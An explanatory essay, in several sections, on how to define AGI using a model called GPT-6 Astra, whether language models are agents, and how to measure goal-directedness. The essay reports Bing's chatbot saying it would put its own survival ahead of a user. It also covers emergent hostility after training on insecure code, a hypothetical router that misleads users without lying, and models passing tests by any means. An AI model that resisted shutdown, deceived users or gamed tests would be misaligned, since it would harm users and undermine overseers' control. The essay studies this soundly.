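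Which rule is better depends on whether one ability can compensate for the lack of another. Someone who could form no new memories could not learn a job, however good they were at algebra, which favours Fourati's approach. But a deaf person would score zero for hearing, and so zero on the geometric mean, which would wrongly imply that deaf people lack general intelligence. Neither rule seems right for every ability, and the profile in the table is more informative than any average of it.

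The published scores stop at GPT-5, so we don't know how Astra would score. It would presumably do better than GPT-5 on reasoning, given its results on ARC-AGI-3. Its score for storing memories is harder to predict. In Codex, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier sessions, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat long inputs and searches as ways of working around missing memory, so they might still give it zero. A model with zero for storing memories and full marks in the other nine abilities would average 90% but have a geometric mean of zero.

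### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and, according to AGI Society, considered success on at least eight to be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person, or a capable professional, can do:

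- follow a new film, including when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- write short biographies without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

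The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, each with little or no human help.

There is good evidence that Astra can do perhaps two of these tasks. It learned unfamiliar games quickly on ARC-AGI-3, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones. It can also formalise proofs. AGI Society reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found that proof, so the discovery does not count towards Astra's total. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 53.3% and 64.5% on two sets of FrontierCode programming tasks, which is too low to suggest that it can reliably write bug-free programs. OpenAI's launch post gives no results for the film, the novel or the prizes.

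The pass mark of eight is also higher than it looks, because a system that did all seven ordinary tasks would still have to do one of the three great ones, which hardly any human being has ever done. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard tangible, but the list is ten months older than that definition and much harder to meet, since very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Failing this test would therefore not show that Astra is below human level, though passing it would be strong evidence that it isn't.

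### Where Astra was never tested

According to AGI Society, by 10 September researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge chats by text with a human and a machine and has to say which is human. For this test, AGI Society could cite results only for earlier GPT models. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when instructed to play a particular character. Astra would probably pass too, but the result would add little because people have mostly stopped treating this test as decisive.

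Other tests need a body. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. OpenAI's launch tables include no such test, nor any test of hearing, understanding other people's feelings or learning a job over several weeks. For judging general intelligence, these gaps matter more than another high score in mathematics. They are not evidence that Astra would fail such tests, so anyone who says that it can or cannot do these things is guessing.

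### Was Astra a turning point?

A claim that AGI arrived with Astra also implies that Astra did something its predecessors and rivals had not. The evidence for this in OpenAI's own tables is mixed. Astra was far better than its predecessors at office routines and unfamiliar games. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it scored 61.2, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also beat it by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. If Astra counted as AGI because of its overall ability, there was a similar case for counting Fable 5.1 as AGI.

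One response is that there was no turning point in September because AGI had arrived years earlier. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports this view from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued for it with Peter Norvig in a 2023 essay. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. He considers text prediction special because doing it well requires knowledge of the world and makes an unlimited range of requests possible. He treats generality as separate from performance, so a system can be general even if it performs poorly.

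This position is consistent and fits the plain meaning of "general". It also explains why the first chatbots felt so different from chess engines. But it means the term no longer describes something people are still waiting for. An employer wondering whether to hire, or a government worried about losing control of AI, needs to know how well the systems do things, as well as whether they can attempt them.

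### The case against calling Astra AGI

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, accepts that today's systems do a lot but objects to how they learned to do it. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason much better. Chollet similarly defines intelligence as efficient learning. DeepMind deliberately based its levels on what a system can do, regardless of the process.

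Bach's objection matters in practice where examples are scarce, because a system that needs millions of them will do badly there. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the objection, since Astra learned most of the games in fewer moves than the median successful person. But Astra, unlike a child, had already been through a training run on more than 100,000 chips.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster. Taken alone, that would support the claim that Astra is AGI, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions. But he objects that Astra lacks a creative spark. OpenAI's mathematical results make this objection harder to maintain. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 240 apart, and Astra helped to lower that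 bound to 186. However, Astra may not have supplied the ideas, and improving a known bound may not take the creativity Goertzel has in mind.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is very likely right, but whether such failures matter depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must match every human ability, a single odd failure outweighs everything else a system can do. People fail at trivial things too, such as seeing through optical illusions. Walsh makes a more useful point about testing, which is that ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of intelligence and there may never be a single test that covers all of it.

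Marcus reacted more warmly to Astra than his reputation suggests. In an early post, which gleem quotes in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called the model "pretty impressive" and felt vindicated that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, since he had argued for such models for nearly a decade. He was much less impressed with Huang and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) makes the same complaint.

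Huang has an incentive to make the claim, which is a good reason not to take his word for it but doesn't show that he is wrong. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after the post, so if he meant to raise the price, it didn't work. AGI Society makes the better objection that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test, so their claims can't be checked.

### Why the definitions are coming apart

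One possible explanation for this disagreement is that the differences between definitions of AGI matter more as systems get closer to meeting them. When AGI was a distant prospect, nobody had to choose a definition. In people, the relevant abilities usually come together. Someone who can prove difficult theorems can normally also remember last week, notice that a blank answer is a technical fault and make a cup of coffee. Researchers in 2002 could therefore say "human-level AI" and expect one machine to meet every definition at about the same time.

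Language models have gained those abilities in a different order and years apart. They met a definition based on breadth early and arguably met one based on learning new games in September 2026, but they did not meet those based on expert work or lasting memory. On this explanation, the arguments do not show that critics keep changing their standards, though some may. People had always used several definitions of AGI, which seemed like one while AI was far from meeting any of them.

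### Should people stop using the term?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, although his company's charter is about building it. Johnson also argues that AGI has no stable definition by which anyone could judge that Astra qualifies, so she does not believe that it does.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the term does harm as well as causing confusion, because it creates an illusion that people agree on a goal and makes political choices about what AI should be for look technical. The paper recommends that researchers name specific goals instead. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that no single threshold of ability would suddenly transform the economy, because companies take years to adopt a technology.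 If they are right, there is little reason to argue about when AGI arrives.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the term "AGI", because people need a way to talk about machines that could do most of what people do. Such machines would raise problems over jobs and control that no narrow system raises. The term is usable when it is defined as specifically as METR defines it. A reader who knows that METR means expert work on projects lasting months can disagree with a forecast about it, but can't do the same with "AGI has arrived" if the term is left undefined.

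The term "AGI" has been hard to define precisely, even in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, who had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. To determine whether AGI had been reached, the companies tried a decision by the board, then a profit figure, then a panel of experts. They eventually replaced the term with dates and a cap on payments.

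## ChatGPT and the question whether a text predictor can be an agent

People could still disagree about whether a system has any goals even if it met most definitions of AGI. ChatGPT is a useful case because OpenAI developed it in stages. GPT-3, from 2020, was a base model that only continued text. In early 2022, OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, using human ratings as the reward, to produce InstructGPT. ChatGPT, released that November, applied similar training to conversation. Later versions could also search the web, run code and work through long tasks.

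The agent, if there is one, could be the network, the character whose lines the network writes, or the whole system including the harness. The case that a 2020 network on its own was an agent is weak. The case is much stronger for a current assistant with tools, unless agency requires being alive or having goals that nobody else supplied.

### One prompt inside and outside a chat

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally show where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In an ordinary chat, the model responds to this line with a poem, but here it continued with a quotation mark, a series of brackets and the settings of a Python notebook, as if the line came from a file of code.

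Opus 4.6 is not a base model, but Marks and colleagues report that its output outside a chat looks very similar to a base model's. The notebook is a sensible prediction of how the text would continue, because files like that do contain such sentences. The apparent wish to help appears only when the text is laid out as a conversation, even though the parameters are the same in both cases, so it would be odd to attribute that wish to the network itself.

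A second test compares an assistant with its base model. The prompt, written in the user's voice, says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the user gives the assistant. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants with different tasks and sides of the coin, it strongly favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The unfinished line was the user's, so training had changed how the model continues the user's text as well as the assistant's.

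### The case that a text predictor has no goals

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make the best-known sceptical argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that language pairs form with meaning, but the training text contains only form. People speak to convey something to a listener, and they keep track of what the listener knows. A language model never shared thoughts with anyone during training, so it produces text without any intention to communicate. Readers supply the intention themselves, as they do with any fluent writing. They call the model a "stochastic parrot" because it only stitches together forms it has seen, according to their probabilities.

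This is a good reason to distrust what a model writes about itself. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised to deliver products to a customer "in person", wearing a navy blue blazer. A sentence such as "I want to help you" could be equally empty. The broader claim, that no model of the world lies behind the text, is now harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that predicted how guards would move in an unfamiliar maze and checked them against the game. Its text plainly rested on some model of how the guards moved, though one can still deny that Astra grasps what a guard is.

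Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives a newer version of the argument, based on a distinction between intrinsic and derived aboutness. When someone sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog", the thought is intrinsically about the dog, because it is about the dog for the person who has it. A thermometer's "22°C" has only derived aboutness, because it is about the temperature only when people read it that way. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with the wrong reading is merely faulty. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. In Keshet's view, drawing tokens at random varies a model's output but doesn't make the model the author of a choice. Written reasoning doesn't either, because a model that generates several answers and picks the most frequent one has not weighed reasons.

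Keshet concludes that language models cannot bear moral responsibility. Moral responsibility requires more than having a goal, since a dog chasing a rabbit has a goal and nobody holds it morally responsible. One can therefore agree with Keshet about responsibility and still think that a model pursues goals.

The paper also describes only part of the training. It says that models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no role until afterwards. In reinforcement learning, however, sampling is part of the training. Rather like mutation in evolution, it produces the variety from which training selects.

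### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves open

As a description of ChatGPT's output, "text predictor" leaves open whether the system has goals, since a system could produce one token at a time with or without them. When a skilled negotiator works only by email, each word they might type next has some probability, given everything so far. A system that matched those probabilities exactly would negotiate and plan just as well.

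As a description of training, the phrase "text predictor" covers how developers arrived at the parameters, not what the parameters do. Marks and colleagues point out that a network needs a procedure for multiplying if it is to reliably continue worked solutions that involve multiplication, even though its developers did not set out to train one. The way a system was trained also cannot prove that it has a goal. Training optimised AlphaFold for accuracy, but AlphaFold does not pursue accuracy or anything else.

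*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) gives sceptics an argument based on how base models are trained. During training, a base model's predictions don't affect the text it receives next, which comes from the training file. Suppose a network could make its next thousand predictions easy by writing "ha ha ha". This would work when the network generates text freely, because its output becomes its input. It would gain nothing in training, because the file continues as before and training penalises the bad prediction. Training on text prediction therefore never rewards a token for its effect on later text. This is a strong reason to doubt that a base model steers its text towards an outcome of its own.

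### Characters with goals that the network lacks

A network with no goals can still write about people who have them. In one story that Marks and colleagues gave to the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. The model had David write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda did not know. But the network did not want the job, and if the story had begun differently, it would have made David generous.

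Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. They build on a 2022 online essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, which treats a language model as a simulator and its characters as "simulacra". The simulator determines what a character does without sharing the character's aims, much as the laws of physics determine what a person does but have no aims. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense".

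On one view, a chatbot's character is like the object in a game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot need not pick one. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and each answer narrows the range of objects that would still fit. If the user gives up, the chatbot names one of them. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the same answers. Similarly, on this view, the model starts with many characters that suit the conversation, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

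Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its object in a hidden monologue. Current reasoning models have somewhere to write it down, so they can commit to an object or a plan in a way that the chatbots of early 2023 usually could not.

The role-play view explains some alarming behaviour. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The training text is full of machines that defend themselves, and the conversation had called for such a character, so the reply need not reveal a hidden self. It is also unclear whether the character would be trying to save the servers, the program running for all users, or just one conversation.

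The explanation is only mildly reassuring. People can still lose real money to a chatbot that is playing a swindler if it can send emails. Shanahan and colleagues admit that for systems that can act, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to seem "a little moot". They also limit their argument to base models, and think reinforcement learning may make the simulator harder to distinguish from the character.

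### Is anyone behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to trained assistants. In their account, training after the base model stage mostly refines one character, which they call the Assistant. People can then predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what this character believes and wants.

Some strange results fit this account well. When researchers train a model to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests, it may start to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if each example is also evidence about what sort of character would write such code, but it would be hard to explain if training changed only coding habits. The broader hostility does not appear when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because a helpful character would also do as asked.

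There is also evidence from inside the networks. Anthropic describes a project in which researchers mapped characters in the internal activity of several open-weight models and found a pattern linked to assistant-like behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that the same pattern already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred result. They describe several views of where agency could lie in an AI assistant. On the "operating system" view, the network itself is neutral and any goals belong to the Assistant character. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

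They also describe a "router", a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks. With a router, a system can serve an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know, so no character lies, but the user still gets a misleading answer.

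The cat poem is evidence against the shoggoth view, since a network with its own agenda might be expected to show some sign of it outside a chat. The purest form of the engine view is harder to square with the coin flip, where the Assistant's preferences may have leaked into other characters, including the user, or the network may have acquired preferences itself. The results don't show which explanation is right, and Marks and colleagues don't claim to know.

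The comparison with fiction also has a limit. Unlike a model playing Sherlock Holmes, whose London and Watson are imaginary, a model playing an AI assistant has real users, edits real files and gets error messages when it makes a mistake. If the role is accurate and governs nearly everything the system does, calling it "only a role" makes little practical difference.

### What reinforcement learning adds

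Butlin starts his positive account by contrasting two programs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label photographs by comparing each answer with the correct one, and its answers had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN, a DeepMind system, learned to play Atari games using the score as feedback. Each move changed what appeared on the screen, and a move that scored nothing could be necessary for scoring later. Butlin counts DQN as an agent but not AlexNet, because only DQN learned to choose outputs for their effects over a series of interactions.

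DQN estimates a value, Q(s, a), for the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a system learned programming this way. Running the tests before changing anything earns no reward, so R is 0, but it leads to a state where the best action is worth 0.7. If the system had valued running the tests at 0.2 and γ is 1, the difference is 0.5, and the estimate rises. Over many attempts, credit passes back from the final success to the steps that made it possible.

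Developers of language models mostly use other methods, which score a whole attempt and then raise or lower the probability of all its tokens. A late result still affects the probability of early tokens, which is the feature that matters to Butlin.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on one decision task with different rewards. When the reward depended on the final outcome, the model's choices resembled those of a planner that considers all the remaining steps. When the reward scored each step separately, they resembled those of a rule that looks only one step ahead. The difference persisted when the researchers reworded the task. A control with shuffled descriptions indicated that the model was using what the descriptions meant, which is some evidence against the view that such models handle only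 form. The task had a small, fixed set of actions, so we can infer little from the result about how well commercial assistants plan. But it does show that changing the reward can change whether a token predictor learns to look more than one step ahead.

The 2022 version of ChatGPT is a borderline agent. Its training gave each reply a single score. If the whole reply counts as one output, producing it is like pulling a slot machine, where each pull pays out and changes nothing else. Butlin denies that systems trained only on problems of this kind are generally agents. If each token counts as an output, earlier tokens affect later ones, and ChatGPT barely qualifies as an agent. An assistant trained on long tasks with tools qualifies much more clearly, because its actions change files and it receives the results as input.

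None of this shows that the assistant wants the reward. Butlin points out in later slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, that in a simple training set-up the reward changes the parameters only after the network has processed its input, so it makes no difference to how the network handles that input. A model rewarded for passing tests might end up trying to write working code, trying to pass tests by any means, or with a set of useful habits but no single goal. We can tell which only by experimenting on the trained model.

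Butlin's emphasis on training history has the odd consequence that a network that learned to copy every move of a reinforcement learning system would not be an agent, because its own training never depended on the results of those moves. Butlin accepts this. The history may well explain why a system has a goal, but someone deciding whether to give either system a bank password would have no reason to treat them differently.

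### The network or the whole system

A harness gives the system components that the network lacks. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model drives each character. Software stores a character's observations, beliefs and desires, and calls on the model to reflect on them and form a plan. Deleting a stored belief would take it away from the character without changing any of the network's parameters, and the character might carry on with the same plan if the network were replaced with a similar one. Both are reasons to call the whole system the agent.

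Engineers already tend to talk this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is mostly simple software, and the network supplies nearly all the skill. But having a skill is different from having a goal, since the same network can work on opposite sides of a negotiation in two different harnesses.

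In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual system. When an assistant buys a plane ticket, for example, a company has written its general instructions, a user has chosen the trip and an airline has designed the website. This wider view helps in deciding who is responsible, but is less useful for predicting whether the assistant will look for another way to pay when the first card fails, because that depends mainly on the running system.

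### What philosophers require of an agent

Daniel Dennett's account, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is among the easiest to satisfy. One can predict a thing's behavior from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would rationally do. If the third method reliably gives useful predictions that would be hard to get otherwise, Dennett sees no further fact about whether the thing "really" has beliefs. A coding agent often passes this test, since one can predict, without knowing anything about its parameters, that it will try a second repair after the first one fails.

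The method also fails in some cases. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. It is hard to find a sensible set of beliefs and desires that predicts this.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a narrower condition, that an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. AlphaZero does this when it searches. Butlin goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that systems that search ahead in this way can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A language model that writes "if I delete this file, the tests will fail" seems to do something similar, provided the sentence affects what it does next.

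Other accounts tie agency to life. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that an agent must be a distinct individual, start some of its interactions with its surroundings and follow norms. Wissuchek and Zschech combine these conditions with another account and judge that large models meet the combined list better than earlier kinds of AI. But they read the conditions more loosely than the 2009 paper, in which an individual is a system that keeps itself in existence and its norms come from that need. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies because it would otherwise die. ChatGPT does nothing to maintain its servers, and it does not start to break down when it fails a task. A language model in a robot would have a body but still wouldn't have to keep itself alive.

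This may be the right account of what living things have in common, but something that isn't alive can still cause harm, as a guided missile can.

Another proposed requirement for agency is that the goals be the agent's own. Developers and users supply most of an assistant's goals, but people also get many of theirs from parents, employers and evolution, so getting goals from outside can't by itself rule out agency. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier suggests that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It is often up to a coding agent how to fix a bug, but usually not whether to work on bugs. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require that a system's history, abilities and surroundings shape its goals, and that its actions and goals shape these in return. An assistant with fixed parameters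 can meet this requirement only to the extent that its notes and surroundings change.

The verdicts for the three stages depend heavily on the account:

| What agency requires | GPT-3 | ChatGPT in 2022 | Current assistant with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and goals that predict behaviour | Only for its characters | Often, within a conversation | Often, over a whole job |
| Outputs learned for their later effects | No | Borderline | Yes, if trained on long tasks |
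| Modelling the outcomes of possible actions | Only for its characters | Little evidence | Probably, in some tasks |
| Keeping itself in existence | No | No | No |
| Answering for its own commitments | No | No | No, according to Keshet |

### Consciousness is a separate question

Pursuing a goal is different from having experiences, and evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other. The goal of winning explains AlphaZero's moves, but few people think it feels anything when it wins. Shanahan and colleagues deny that anyone is "at home" in a chatbot. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences.

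Butlin's slides also separate the two. They list consciousness as a condition for a state to feel good or bad, in addition to the state's role in guiding action. Butlin responds to the claim that only self-maintaining systems have interests by arguing that animals have good and bad feelings about events such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could in principle copy the internal processes behind those feelings.

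Learning that no language model feels anything would help us a great deal in deciding how to treat them, but hardly at all in predicting what an assistant will do when a command fails and it still has access to the company's files.

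## Measuring whether language-model agents pursue goals

Someone who tells an AI agent to make a shop profitable needs to know whether the agent's decisions serve that goal, whether it will still be working towards the goal next month, and whether it will start choosing goals of its own. An agent could do well on one of these and badly on the others. There is good evidence that a language model can pursue a goal given in its prompt through a short task. The evidence that models keep to a goal for months is much weaker. When researchers let models choose their own goals, most of the models chose differently from people.

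### An agent in a small maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on moving through a grid to a goal cell. The model received the whole grid as text and moved up, down, left or right, one step at a time. Each run ended when the model reached the goal or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required. The grids had 7 to 15 cells per side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

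The researchers showed the model the whole grid because language-model agents, including leading ones, do badly when they can see only part of it. With a partial view, it would have been hard to tell whether a lost agent lacked the goal or the ability to reach it.

The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. It always chose a best move on open floors, but only 67% of the time in the densest mazes. This pattern fits an agent that steers towards the goal and makes more mistakes as the task gets harder. Rotating the grid, mirroring it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so a simple habit such as preferring to go right cannot explain the results.

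The researchers then added keys. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

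Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt therefore explains most, but not all, of the model's behaviour.

### Looking for a map and a plan inside the model

An agent that walks into a dead end may have no goal, or it may have a goal but represent the walls in the wrong places. To distinguish these cases, the researchers tried to read the model's representation of the grid from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict a cell's contents from its coordinates and some of the activations.

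The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It was imprecise about walls, but it placed the goal and the agent within about two cells of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations was right 39% of the time on mid-sized grids.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and about 83% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded one, so many of the mistakes look like correct navigation from an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be luck, because on an open floor two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, and a random move would often match.

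The real grid also predicted about 87% of the model's moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to requiring the probe to give a single position for the agent and a single position for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps matched more moves than the real grid did, but having more candidates also makes a match easier.

A second decoder tested for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time from activations just before the model began its written reasoning and 66% of the time from those just after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, predictions were more accurate from the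 activations before the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore make information about the next move clearer in the activations while weakening information about the longer plan.

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model used the decoded map, the researchers replaced some of its activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. If the model used the map to choose its moves, the moves should have changed. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing them in every layer where the model reads the grid is close to giving it a different grid,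 so that result provides little evidence about whether the model uses the decoded map.

The study therefore did not show that the map and plan inside the model cause its moves. Earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues found such a causal link in a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Arghal and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model in a toy world. Since the goal came from the prompt, their results don't show whether the model has any goals of its own.

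### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

Counting best moves gives a different kind of result for each task. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which builds on Dennett's account in *The Intentional Stance*. MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by supposing it has a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

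Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability p. An observer who thinks the mouse is after the cheese, but not perfectly reliable, predicts that it will go there with probability q. The prediction scores

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) − ln ½

The first two terms are the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what the mouse did. The last term subtracts the result for someone who predicts by tossing a coin. MEG uses the value of q that gives the highest score, which here is p itself. For a mouse that chooses the cheese 90% of the time, the sum is

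0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse chooses the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Scores add up over repeated choices. If the mouse goes to the cheese in nine of ten choices, the total is 3.7 nats, which means the cheese hypothesis makes this record about 40 times as probable as coin tosses do.

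With more than two options, the observer also has to predict which mistakes the agent will make. MEG assumes as little as possible about them. Among all the ways of choosing that would achieve a given average success, it takes the most random one, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. For a single decision, this makes the probability of each action proportional to

exp(β × U)

where U is how much the action achieves of the supposed goal and β is how reliably the agent pursues it. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. MEG tries every β and keeps the one that predicts best, so a clumsy agent can still get some credit for a goal it often misses.

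A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because reliably avoiding something takes as much control as reliably reaching it. An agent always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect.

A low MEG score can reflect a hard task as well as a weak goal. Arghal and colleagues did not compute MEG, but their results allow a rough estimate for their densest mazes, where the model chose a best move 67% of the time. If each step had one best move and the mistakes were spread evenly over the other three, the model could score at most 0.38 nats per move, out of a possible 1.39. On easier grids, the same model with the same goal would score much closer to the maximum.

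MEG is also hard to use outside small examples. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a grid of 40 cells. Computing it requires trying other behaviours in the same environment, so a log of what the agent did is not enough. The calculation may also become unmanageable in large environments, and it would be hard to do for an agent that runs a shop.

### The objection that any behaviour fits some goal

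Suppose a mouse in a maze ignores the cheese and goes left, left, right, left. An observer could say that its goal was to go left, left, right, left, and that it succeeded. Observers can always invent a goal like this afterwards. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from this and related problems that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

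MacDermott and colleagues had already replied to the simplest version of this objection. Their measure lets the observer define goals by outcomes, such as who ends up with the cheese, and leave out the agent's own actions. The invented goal then scores zero. One could also penalise complicated goals. MacDermott and colleagues accept that without a limit of this kind, every predictable agent gets the maximum score, and that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be pointless.

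The observer still has to decide which outcomes to consider, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue convincingly that this is difficult. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem when they widened the target area in a grid from one square to four and measured agents that always took a best route. The agents' scores for reaching the target fell, because even a careless agent could now reach it. But a search over many possible goals still found a high score for reaching the nearest target squares, a narrower goal that nobody had given the agents.

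Changing the environment can often distinguish between goals that explain the same behaviour. In the grid with a locked door, "reach the goal square" and "collect keys" both explain why the model fetched the key. Without the door, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and the model usually left the key alone. No set of experiments can distinguish every pair of goals, but predicting an agent only requires distinguishing those that lead to different behaviour in the situations it will face.

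Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese, where no way of looking for cheese is better than wandering at random. MEG gives every mouse there a score of zero. They object that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all mice count as equally goal-directed. This is less of a problem if zero means no evidence of a goal, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score.

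The case of two mice is harder to answer. If the mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Real agents deal with customers, suppliers and other agents all the time.

The result therefore depends on the observer's choice of outcomes and environment, but once those are fixed, the score does not depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but it is not a matter of opinion.

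### Whether models use all their ability

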